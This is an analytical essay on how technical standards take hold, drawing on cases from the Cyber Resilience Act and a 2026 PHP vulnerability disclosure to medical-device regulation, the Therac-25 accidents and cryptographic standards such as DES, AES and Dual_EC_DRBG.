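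The EU has gone further by making security a legal requirement. Most software licences disclaim liability for flaws, so manufacturers had little reason to agree on how secure a product must be. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most products with software that can connect to a device or a network. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027 they must also design products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

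The act leaves much of the technical detail to standards, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for about 40. Companies that build free software into products they sell bear the main responsibility, while foundations that support free software have lighter duties. Firms had agreed among themselves how to name, score and report flaws, but legislation was needed to forbid selling products with known flaws.

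### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit, one of its developers noticed the first signs of a serious memory flaw. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes what followed. The security team worked out several possible fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work repeatedly stalled. Nobody yet knew how to exploit the flaw, which made it easier to delay. The Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team is moving towards majority decisions. ISO's rules for consensus let a committee overrule a lasting objection in order to avoid this kind of deadlock.

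On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and Google's Wiz team followed on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used only generally available AI models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. Three teams found the same flaw within two weeks, so attackers might well find it too.

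Maintainers, researchers and companies prepared in private for a release on 22 October. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), the plan failed two days before that date, when the CVE numbers of this flaw and a related one began circulating online. Many people started searching for the flaws, and the maintainers moved the release to 21 October. Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. Chainguard, a software distributor, released the repaired version more than six hours before everyone else, which allowed attackers to study the fix. Britain took more than 30 government services offline, and several other European countries closed websites as a precaution.

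Both flaws scored 9.2 on version 4 of CVSS, but that score didn't measure how quickly attacks would succeed. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls. In November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

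Observers disagree about how well coordinated disclosure worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, argues that the secrecy largely held and probably saved many servers, but adds that defenders were lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. His view has good support, since the secret lasted 70 of the planned 72 days and large hosting companies had time to prepare. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, so somebody outside the group may have known already. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, had argued in May that full coordination was impossible for flaws in Linux because they affect too many vendors. PHP has the same problem, because a leak becomes more likely as more organisations need a warning.

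OpenAI has since proposed a common procedure for such cases, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Maintainers and researchers would first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by using AI models to look for ways around it. They would then warn organisations that can protect many users, and after that governments and a wider circle of companies. Operators would continue to get help after the public release. Maintainers would have the final say on early access, which would depend on an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret.

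A leading AI company, OpenAI, drafted this proposal, which fits the incumbent view. OpenAI's models find many of the flaws, and the company benefits if people see those models as a tool for defence. Early warning is also commercially valuable to a hosting company, so the criteria could favour large firms. OpenAI asks for advice on how long the private period should last, the question on which the parties' interests conflict most.

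### Who pays for the shared system

Companies have been less willing to pay for software maintenance than to benefit from it. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps the team sort the reports, but a person makes every decision. Whittaker notes that the number of reports is rising while the number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay their share. This is a free-rider problem, because a company that depends on PHP gets the repairs whether or not it contributes. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for defenders who lack resources, which is useful but doesn't fund maintainers' salaries.

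The CVE programme has a similar weakness on a larger scale. It published about 40,000 new entries in 2024, and that year NIST fell far behind in adding scores and product details to the NVD. The whole industry used the standard, but it depended on a single government contract, under which MITRE runs the programme. That contract almost lapsed in April 2025 before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended it at the last moment.

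Repairs were under way through 2026. A planned amendment, reported in June, would write CISA's role in the CVE programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned that rigid rules could make the programme harder to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise its vulnerability database (Edwards, 2026, *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*). In November, there were still questions about what CISA's new framework for the programme would mean for businesses (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*).

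*CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts faulted an earlier CISA paper on improving the quality of CVE entries for not dealing with software identifiers, the common names that let a computer match a flaw to the programs it affects. The gap matters in an emergency. On the day of the PHP release, operators had to work out whether they were running PHP at all, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The industry settled on names for flaws in 1999, but a catalogue of all the world's software is much more work to keep up to date, and no single firm earns enough from it to do the job for everyone else.

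## The view that regulators make standards hold: medical devices

The third explanation holds that voluntary standards become common practice because governments change what firms gain by following them. Suppose following a standard costs a manufacturer $300,000 but shortens the official review of a new product by two months. If the product will earn $250,000 a month, the manufacturer comes out $200,000 ahead.

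The view also holds that regulators do better by pointing to other people's standards than by writing their own, which is slow. Presenters at a workshop summarised by Narayanan and colleagues said that a new rule can take 10 to 12 years at OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, which still relies heavily on consensus bodies for the content. Medical devices are a good test of the view because the US regulator has had the power both to write standards and to point to existing ones.

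### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 amendments

In 1971 the American company A. H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that sits in the womb. Its string could draw bacteria up into the womb, and many users suffered severe infections. Some became infertile, and several died. More than two million American women had received one by mid-1974, when the company stopped US sales. More than 300,000 claims eventually reached the company's bankruptcy proceedings. The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required evidence of safety for new drugs but not for devices, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act only after a device was on sale.

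As with sulfanilamide, a remedy had already been drafted. In 1970 a government committee had recommended classifying devices by risk, according to the encyclopedia entry *Medical Device Regulation Act*. Congress did this in the *Medical Device Amendments of 1976*. Makers of Class I devices, such as bandages, have only general duties like keeping records. For Class II, the FDA was supposed to write performance standards. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally have to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness and wait for approval.

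Congress also had to deal with devices already in use. In the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010), Peter Barton Hutt, a former chief counsel of the FDA, called this an inherent problem of laws that require approval before sale. The solution was a shorter route to market, called 510(k) after its section number. A manufacturer can avoid full approval by showing that its new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale.

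### One mandatory standard in 21 years

The FDA hardly used its power to write performance standards. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (Institute of Medicine, 2011) notes that Congress's instructions were so detailed that the amendments more than doubled the length of the food and drug act. Each standard needed its own series of public notices, and Class II contained hundreds of device types. In practice the FDA treated Class I and Class II much the same for about 20 years, according to MD+DI's *FDA Regulatory Programs*. In 1990 Congress allowed the FDA to instead use lighter "special controls", such as guidance documents. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, still lists a clip for a large vein under "Class II (performance standards)".

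The first mandatory standard under the amendments, issued in May 1997, covered electrode lead wires, which connect a patient to a monitor. Some of these wires ended in bare metal pins that fitted into a live power cord, and hospital staff sometimes plugged them in by mistake. The FDA had warned hospitals and manufacturers, but Ron Wyden, who chaired a House subcommittee, complained in a 1994 letter that electrocutions were still happening (quoted in Federal Register, 1997). Medtronic, Bard and 3M wanted a softer rule, under which makers would certify, when the FDA reviewed a device, that their wires met a recognised voluntary standard. The Gray Sheet's *Electrode lead wire reg based on international standards sought by device manufacturers* reports their comments.

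This case is strong evidence for both parts of the view. Engineers knew how to make a safe connector and officials had warned everyone, yet hospitals went on using the dangerous wires. When the FDA finally wrote a compulsory standard, it took the technical requirement from an existing IEC standard.

### Recognising other people's standards

Later in 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to recognise all or part of a consensus standard, so that a manufacturer could satisfy part of the review by submitting a declaration of conformity to it. Using a recognised standard remains optional. The FDA has used this power constantly, and its list now contains well over a thousand standards. The latest update, in the FDA's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* (2026), added 35, of which 31 concern dentistry, and extended the transition period for version 3.1 of CVSS, the scoring system for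 software flaws.

The FDA can recognise a standard without accepting everything the committee wrote. For example, the consultancy Freyr Solutions reports that the agency recognised the newest edition of ISO 10993-1, on the biological safety of devices, without its clause on estimating biological risk.

One committee openly wanted faster regulatory review, which only the FDA could provide. In 2001 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published a voluntary standard on how to develop software for medical devices. AAMI's *Medical device software* (2001) states its purpose as shortening regulatory review by cutting the material reviewers have to read, while providing a process that consistently produces safe software.

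A regulator can also make a consensus standard compulsory. The FDA first issued quality rules for device manufacturers in 1978. In 1996 it rewrote them to resemble ISO 9001 and a draft of ISO 13485, which adapts quality management to medical devices. Since 2 February 2026 the US rules have incorporated ISO 13485 itself, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). ISO 13485 is a process standard that covers matters such as how a company controls its designs and suppliers and handles complaints.

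The FDA kept much of the control. US law prevails wherever it conflicts with ISO 13485. If ISO revises the standard, the new edition won't apply in the United States until the FDA amends its rules, according to the FDA's question-and-answer page *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026). Companies with a private auditor's certificate are still subject to FDA inspection, and inspectors can now read internal audit reports that they couldn't see under the old rules.

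This case supports the view less clearly than the lead wires do. Many manufacturers already followed ISO 13485 to sell abroad, so the FDA adopted a standard that had spread without it. But foreign regulators were a large part of the reason the standard had spread.

### Essential requirements and notified bodies in Europe

European governments once tried to write technical details into law. They had to agree on every detail, and a single directive could take ten years or more. In 1985 they split the work between legislators and standards bodies. Legislators now set essential requirements, such as that a device must not endanger patients, and the European Commission asks a standards body, such as CEN or (for electrical products) CENELEC, to work out the details. An annex to each standard shows which legal requirements its clauses cover. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission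 lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must assume that its product meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may use another method, but then has to demonstrate that it is good enough. (The EU AI Act uses the same machinery.)

For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body must also assess the manufacturer. Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations, many of them private, that national authorities designate and supervise. The manufacturer chooses one and pays it to audit the quality system and examine technical documents. If the manufacturer passes, it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. After stricter rules took effect in 2021, there were too few assessors to re-examine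 older devices in time, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028.

The presumption of conformity may matter less than the law suggests. EU rules require manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, and the usual reference for this is IEC 62304, the international standard on processes for developing medical software. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, the current version is not harmonised but represents the state of the art. A manufacturer has good reason to follow it even without the presumption, because the notified body that assesses the device will probably expect it. This is still legal pressure, but it comes through the assessor's expectations rather than a listing in the Official Journal.

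### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Eleven were in use, and between June 1985 and January 1987 they gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from court papers and government records.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path, so the strong beam was extremely dangerous if the turntable was in the wrong position. An older model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied instead on software, which a single programmer had developed over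 several years, partly from older code.

In March 1986, an operator at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software had already looked up the beam settings for X-rays and begun adjusting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for edits throughout that time, but at the end of its first pass the delay routine cleared the flag that triggered the check, so the software missed any later change. A separate task, running at the same moment, did read the correction and set the turntable for electrons. The program never compared the two settings, and the screen showed "beam ready". Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which simultaneous tasks finish.

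The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second. The radiation overwhelmed the machine's sensors, so the display showed an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the machine treated as a minor pause. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did, and the beam came on again. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and said an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, a second patient at the hospital was overdosed in the same way and died within a month. The hospital's physicist then found the cause by practising the edit until he could type it fast enough to reproduce the fault.

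The last overdose, at Yakima in Washington state, had a different cause. While the machine was being set up, the software added one to a counter on each pass through a routine, and it checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command just when the counter was at zero. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

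The Therac-20 contained the same editing flaw. At the University of Chicago, the hardware stopped the beam, so the flaw only blew fuses, mostly when new students were practising. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, without justifying the number.

The FDA let the Therac-25 onto the market through the 510(k) route. After the Tyler accidents, it declared the machine defective and asked AECL for a documented test plan. AECL replied that no single test plan existed. In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and it later required hardware interlocks. Leveson and Turner call the agency's response impressive, but they give most of the credit for getting the machine fixed to its users, who found the faults and pressed a slow manufacturer to act.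 In March 1987 the users, AECL and the regulators agreed on a course of action in one day.

### From Therac-25 to IEC 62304

The IEC published IEC 62304 in May 2006, 19 years after the last overdose, and the standard's connection to the accidents is indirect. After the accidents, the FDA extended its procedures and guidelines to software. In 1990 Congress authorised controls on how manufacturers design devices, and the FDA added these to its quality rules in 1996. Manufacturers now had to prove more about their software, and AAMI's committee wanted a shorter way to prove it.

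IEC 62304 has the same title as the AAMI standard and covers nearly the same processes: development, maintenance, risk management, version control, and handling of reported problems. AAMI had taken its framework from ISO/IEC 12207, a 1995 standard for software in any industry. The accidents probably helped create the demand for evidence, but the content came largely from general software engineering, and the immediate motive was faster review. This fits the regulator view better than the accident view, although the committee members surely knew about Therac-25.

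Some of the requirements would have helped in 1986. Under IEC 62304, for instance, manufacturers must analyse problem reports for trends. AECL told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated one in Hamilton, Ontario, seven months earlier.

### An infusion pump under ISO 14971 and IEC 62304

IEC 62304 works together with ISO 14971, the general standard on risk management for medical devices. An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, illustrates how. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with these pumps between 2005 and 2009. One known fault is "key bounce", in which the pump registers a single key press twice. If a nurse typed 5 to deliver an opioid painkiller at 5 ml an hour, a pump with this fault would run at 55 ml an hour.

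Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer describes the pump's intended use, then traces how a hazard could lead to harm. The hazard is too much of the drug. The hazardous situation, meaning the circumstance in which someone is exposed to the hazard, is a patient connected to a pump running at 55 ml an hour. The harm is that the patient stops breathing.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If the pump runs too fast in one infusion in 100,000, and one in ten of those patients suffers serious harm, the probability of serious harm is one in a million per infusion. At three million infusions a year, the manufacturer should expect about three patients to suffer serious harm. It compares the probability with a limit that it set in advance, which ISO 14971 leaves it to choose. If the limit is one in ten million, the risk is ten times too high.

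The manufacturer must then reduce the risk, preferably by making the design safer, otherwise by adding protective devices, and only as a last resort through warnings. For this pump, the manufacturer could fit a narrow section of tubing that cannot pass more than 10 ml an hour, whatever the software does. It would have to verify that the tubing works, look for new hazards (a narrow tube may block), judge the remaining risk, and keep collecting reports after the pump goes on sale.

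The estimate of one in 100,000 is a weak point because nobody can reliably predict how often an undiscovered software flaw will cause a failure. IEC 62304 avoids this problem in its safety classification by having the manufacturer assume that the software will fail, then ask what harm could follow despite any protections outside the software. Class C means that death or serious injury is possible, Class B means that a lesser injury is possible, and Class A means that there is no possible injury or no unacceptable risk.

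| Pump | Worst result of a software failure | Class | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on flow | the patient stops breathing | C | everything below, plus a detailed design for each unit of software |
| Tubing limits flow to 10 ml an hour | a double dose, assumed to cause only drowsiness | B | everything below, plus a documented architecture and tests of how the parts fit together |
| Tubing fixes flow at 5 ml an hour, and software only shows the time | no injury | A | planning, requirements, testing of the whole program, records of problems |

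The second pump's software would also be in Class A if the manufacturer could show that the pump's remaining risk was acceptable. Manufacturers have less paperwork to do under the class system when a device has independent hardware protection, which discourages them from removing interlocks as AECL did.

Neither standard sets a maximum number of faults. In *The Therac-25* (2017), Leveson argues that standards for safety-critical software concentrate on whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly, while almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements. For example, if nobody specified a maximum rate for this drug, the pump's software passes its tests when it accurately delivers 55 ml an hour.

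### Approval by similarity

A company that uses the 510(k) route usually needs no clinical data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016). In the mid-1990s the FDA received about 5,000 notifications a year under this route and cleared 98% of them, MD+DI reports. Critics object that the FDA can clear a device because it is similar to an older one that nobody ever tested properly, and that small differences add up over several generations. The ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed together, reached the US market this way in 2005. It shed metal particles into patients' bodies, and its maker recalled it and a related model in 2010, after selling about 93,000 worldwide. In 2011 an Institute of Medicine panel recommended replacing the 510(k) route.

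The FDA Law Blog defends the route as suited to the wide range of moderate-risk devices, since the new device must have the same intended use as the old one, be at least as safe and effective, and raise no different questions of safety. The 98% figure also proves little on its own, since companies with weak cases may withdraw their applications or never apply.

This defence is reasonable for products that change slowly. It is much weaker for a device like the Therac-25, which did the same job as earlier machines but lacked the parts that had made them safe. Standards can help by giving reviewers something other than a device's predecessor to compare it with. Since 2019 the FDA has allowed makers of some familiar types of device to meet published performance criteria instead of comparing their device directly with an earlier one.

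### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a valid European certificate while filling many of them with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Around 300,000 women in dozens of countries had received PIP implants. The founder went to prison, and in 2021, after years of conflicting judgments, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

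TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system, not to test implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court partly agreed, holding that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. EU rules now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. These audits address the method of the fraud but not the assessors' incentives, because manufacturers still choose and pay their assessors.

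The American arrangement did better here. FDA staff inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and found serious manufacturing failures, and the agency never approved the company's implants. The inspection concerned PIP's saltwater-filled implants, so it doesn't prove that the FDA would have caught the silicone fraud, but it supports the FDA's refusal to accept a private certificate in place of an inspection.

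### Who writes the standards, and how they age

When regulators refer to a standard, the people who wrote it gain some influence over the law. Of the 25 full members of AAMI's software committee in 2001, 18 worked for companies in the industry. The others were three consultants, two trade association staff, one person from a testing laboratory and one FDA official. None represented a hospital or patients. Leveson warns that company input creates conflicts of interest, and that firms may stop investing in safety once they have met the standard.

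The usual reply is that most of the people who know how to build these devices work for the companies. The FDA official also co-chaired the committee, and the agency can leave out clauses it dislikes, as it did with ISO 10993-1. That works for a regulator with its own experts, but noticing that a necessary clause is missing is much harder than striking out a weak one.

An outdated standard is harder to fix. All 30 countries that voted in ISO approved IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) to IEC 62304, which was meant partly to help manufacturers with older software meet European law. Producing a full second edition has been much more difficult. One draft failed, and the next, in 2025, drew almost 1,500 comments. The 2025 draft would replace the three safety classes with two levels, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025). The Johner Institute thinks publication may slip to 2029,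 23 years after the first edition.

In the meantime, manufacturers have to show auditors that they follow a text more than 15 years old. The Johner Institute says the chapter on software requirements is so muddled that documents that follow it can be useless to programmers. It reports that even some large companies write two versions of these documents, one for auditors and one for developers.

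## The view that agreement follows open testing: cryptography

Device makers can write one set of documents for auditors and another for developers because outsiders have no quick way to show that a process standard isn't working. Outsiders can show a failure quickly in cryptography, the science of protecting information with secret keys. Anyone who reads a message without the key has broken the system, and others can repeat the attack to check. According to the fourth explanation, which builds on this, a field converges once rivals accept the same test and anyone can show that a candidate fails it.

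A cipher is a method of scrambling data with a key. Since the 19th century, cryptographers have tried to design ciphers that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key, so a designer can publish the whole method for others to attack. One successful attack is enough to reject the cipher, but it could survive many attacks and still be broken later. If agreement follows open testing, cryptographers should agree quickly on which ciphers to reject and more slowly on which to trust.

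### DES and its 56-bit key

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM eventually supplied one, with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM wanted 64 bits, and they compromised on 56. The Bureau published the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

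DES replaces groups of bits with others according to fixed tables. IBM kept its reasons for choosing those tables secret, and some people suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. In 1990, 13 years after DES became a standard, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack that compares how a cipher scrambles pairs of similar messages. They found that the tables made DES unusually resistant to it. IBM later confirmed that its designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

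The argument over key length lasted longer. Smid (2021), in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, recounts that a 1977 workshop found 48 bits unacceptable, 56 acceptable and 64 better. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. The Bureau maintained that 56 bits were enough for the intended use. Nobody outside the secret agencies had built such a machine, so both sides relied on estimates. Meanwhile, banks adopted DES, and it became the de facto standard for commercial products. When the government reviewed DES every five years, organisations that had already installed it tended to favour keeping it.

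A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. In 1997 thousands of computers found the right one in 96 days, in a contest run by the company RSA Laboratories. Some people still doubted that a real attacker could gather so much computing power. In 1998 the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two partners responded by building Deep Crack, a dedicated machine that cost about $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take about nine days, and finding the right one would take half that on average. Deep Crack found its key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible values.

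Deep Crack settled the argument by showing that an attack cost little enough for many criminals to afford. Designers could also use its speed to choose the next key length. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take the machine about 10²⁰ years to break.

In October 1999 NIST said it could no longer support DES for many applications and told agencies to use Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times and is about a third as fast. Replacing DES equipment took much longer than demonstrating the cipher's weakness, and NIST did not withdraw DES altogether until May 2005, seven years after Deep Crack.

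### A secret cipher that few people wanted

In April 1993 the US government had announced a possible successor, SKIPJACK, a classified cipher that outsiders could not test. It came inside a tamper-resistant device called the Clipper Chip, along with an escrow system that let government agents with a court order recover the key.

The government tried to reassure people by letting five outside experts study SKIPJACK. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but Smid writes that they changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a security failure in the escrow protocol. Companies also worried that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the US government could get. By 2001 the scheme was virtually dead.

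The five experts seem to have been right about SKIPJACK. When the government published the cipher in 1998, cryptographers considered it strong for its 80-bit key. The escrow system would have put off many buyers even if the cipher had been public from the start, so secrecy alone does not explain why SKIPJACK failed.

### The AES contest, 1997–2000

NIST began again in January 1997 by asking the public what the new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) should do. Participants at a workshop that April, rather than officials, settled on keys of at least 128 bits. NIST called for entries in September. Each team had to submit a full specification, working code and an analysis of known attacks, and agree to let everyone use the cipher free of charge if it won. NIST had no money to pay outside researchers. It could offer entrants the honour of winning and other researchers a good subject for papers,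 but it wasn't at all sure that this would be enough.

NIST received 21 entries, of which 15 were complete. The entrants included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and Japan's NTT as well as university researchers. About 200 people came to the first conference in August 1998 and proposed attacks from the audience. A group of cryptographers, several of whom had designed rival entries, broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, on the day it was presented.

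By the second conference, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five candidates. NIST asked the audience which candidates should advance. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes for and 1 against, while LOKI97 and FROG each got 1 for and 86 against. The poll was unofficial, but its top five were the five finalists NIST chose that August: Rijndael, RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent.

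Choosing among the finalists was harder because nobody had broken any of them, so cryptographers compared their security margins. Each cipher repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and cryptographers test attacks on versions with fewer rounds. By 2000 the best published attacks reached 7 of the 10 rounds that Rijndael uses with a 128-bit key, and 9 of Serpent's 32. Serpent had the larger margin, but Rijndael was faster on most equipment.

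Attacking the ciphers could not show how much security margin was worth giving up for speed. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that NIST considered giving each finalist a numerical score, but decided against it because people disagreed about the weights and any total would have been open to dispute. NIST's team instead read 37 conference papers and 136 sets of public comments and made an overall judgement, with security first. It also rejected having several winners, mainly because manufacturers would have had to build all of them into their products.

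In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, which became the standard at the end of 2001. The losing teams accepted the result with little protest. Over the next decade, the best published general attack on the full cipher was only about four times faster than trying every 128-bit key. This history fits the view's prediction quite well. Public attacks removed the weak entries within months, but the final choice took more than another year and depended on people trusting NIST's judgement.

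### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST then lost much of that trust. Ciphers need unpredictable keys, which computers make with random number generators. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four generators, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

The generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. The generator holds a secret number *s*. In each step it calculates *s*Q and outputs the point's first coordinate with 16 bits removed. It then calculates *s*P, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number.

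Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Nobody else can tell whether they know it. From one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, one of which gives *s*Q. Multiplying *s*Q by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next secret number. A little more output shows which guess was right, and from then on the attacker can predict everything the generator produces, including other people's encryption keys.

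In 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom, applied for a patent that described this back door and ways to prevent it. In 2006 researchers in Norway and the Netherlands showed that the generator's output was not quite random. NIST published the standard anyway, and ISO had already approved the generator in one of its own standards. At a conference in August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained how the back door could work, without accusing anyone of having built it. That November the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances.

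NIST left the generator in place. An appendix let users generate their own points, but products had to use the published ones to pass the government's validation programme. RSA Security had made the generator the default in a widely used software toolkit in 2004, although many cryptographers assumed that nobody would choose one so slow. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

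In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption standards. The New York Times reported that internal memos appeared to confirm the back door in Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days NIST advised against using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the generator from a draft in April 2014 and published the revised standard in June 2015. Six months later the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. The firewalls used the generator with a different Q, and in 2012 an intruder had replaced that Q with another, which made it possible to decrypt customers' traffic.

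An outside panel told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers of its own and not simply defer to the NSA. In 2016 NIST adopted written procedures for cryptographic standards, which Smid summarises as openness, balance, transparency, integrity and technical merit.

This case fits the view poorly. Outsiders found the weakness early, but they could only show that a back door was possible, since proving that it existed required *d*, which nobody has published. Dual_EC_DRBG was also not competing against rivals in a contest with a rule for elimination, so NIST could hear the criticism and do nothing. The formal consensus processes at ISO and its American counterpart, ANSI, had also approved the generator.

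### SHA-3

The Snowden documents appeared while NIST was finishing another contest, this one for a new hash function. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can find two files with the same fingerprint. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues showed how to do this for SHA-1, then the usual standard, in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. That was about 2,000 times less work, but still too much to carry out at the time. NIST had a newer family, SHA-2, but its design was similar enough to SHA-1's to cause worry.

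NIST opened a contest for SHA-3 in 2007. It received 64 entries, cut them to 14 and then to 5, and chose Keccak in October 2012. The following year it proposed lowering some of Keccak's security settings to gain speed. Keccak's designers thought this was reasonable, but after the Snowden disclosures many cryptographers suspected NIST of deliberately weakening the standard. NIST restored the original settings before publishing the standard in 2015.

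Most software still uses SHA-2. Nobody has broken it, so companies have little reason to pay for a change. The SHA-3 contest produced agreement on which new design was best, but few people became convinced that they needed one.

### The post-quantum contest and SIKE

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the main public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Nobody had built such a computer, but an eavesdropper could store encrypted messages and decrypt them once one existed. In 2016 NIST called for systems that would resist quantum attacks. It accepted 69 entries at the end of 2017, and researchers broke several within weeks.

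Other entries failed much later. Rainbow, a system for digital signatures, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens of IBM showed in February 2022 how to find one of its secret keys in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST chose four systems to standardise and kept four others for further study.

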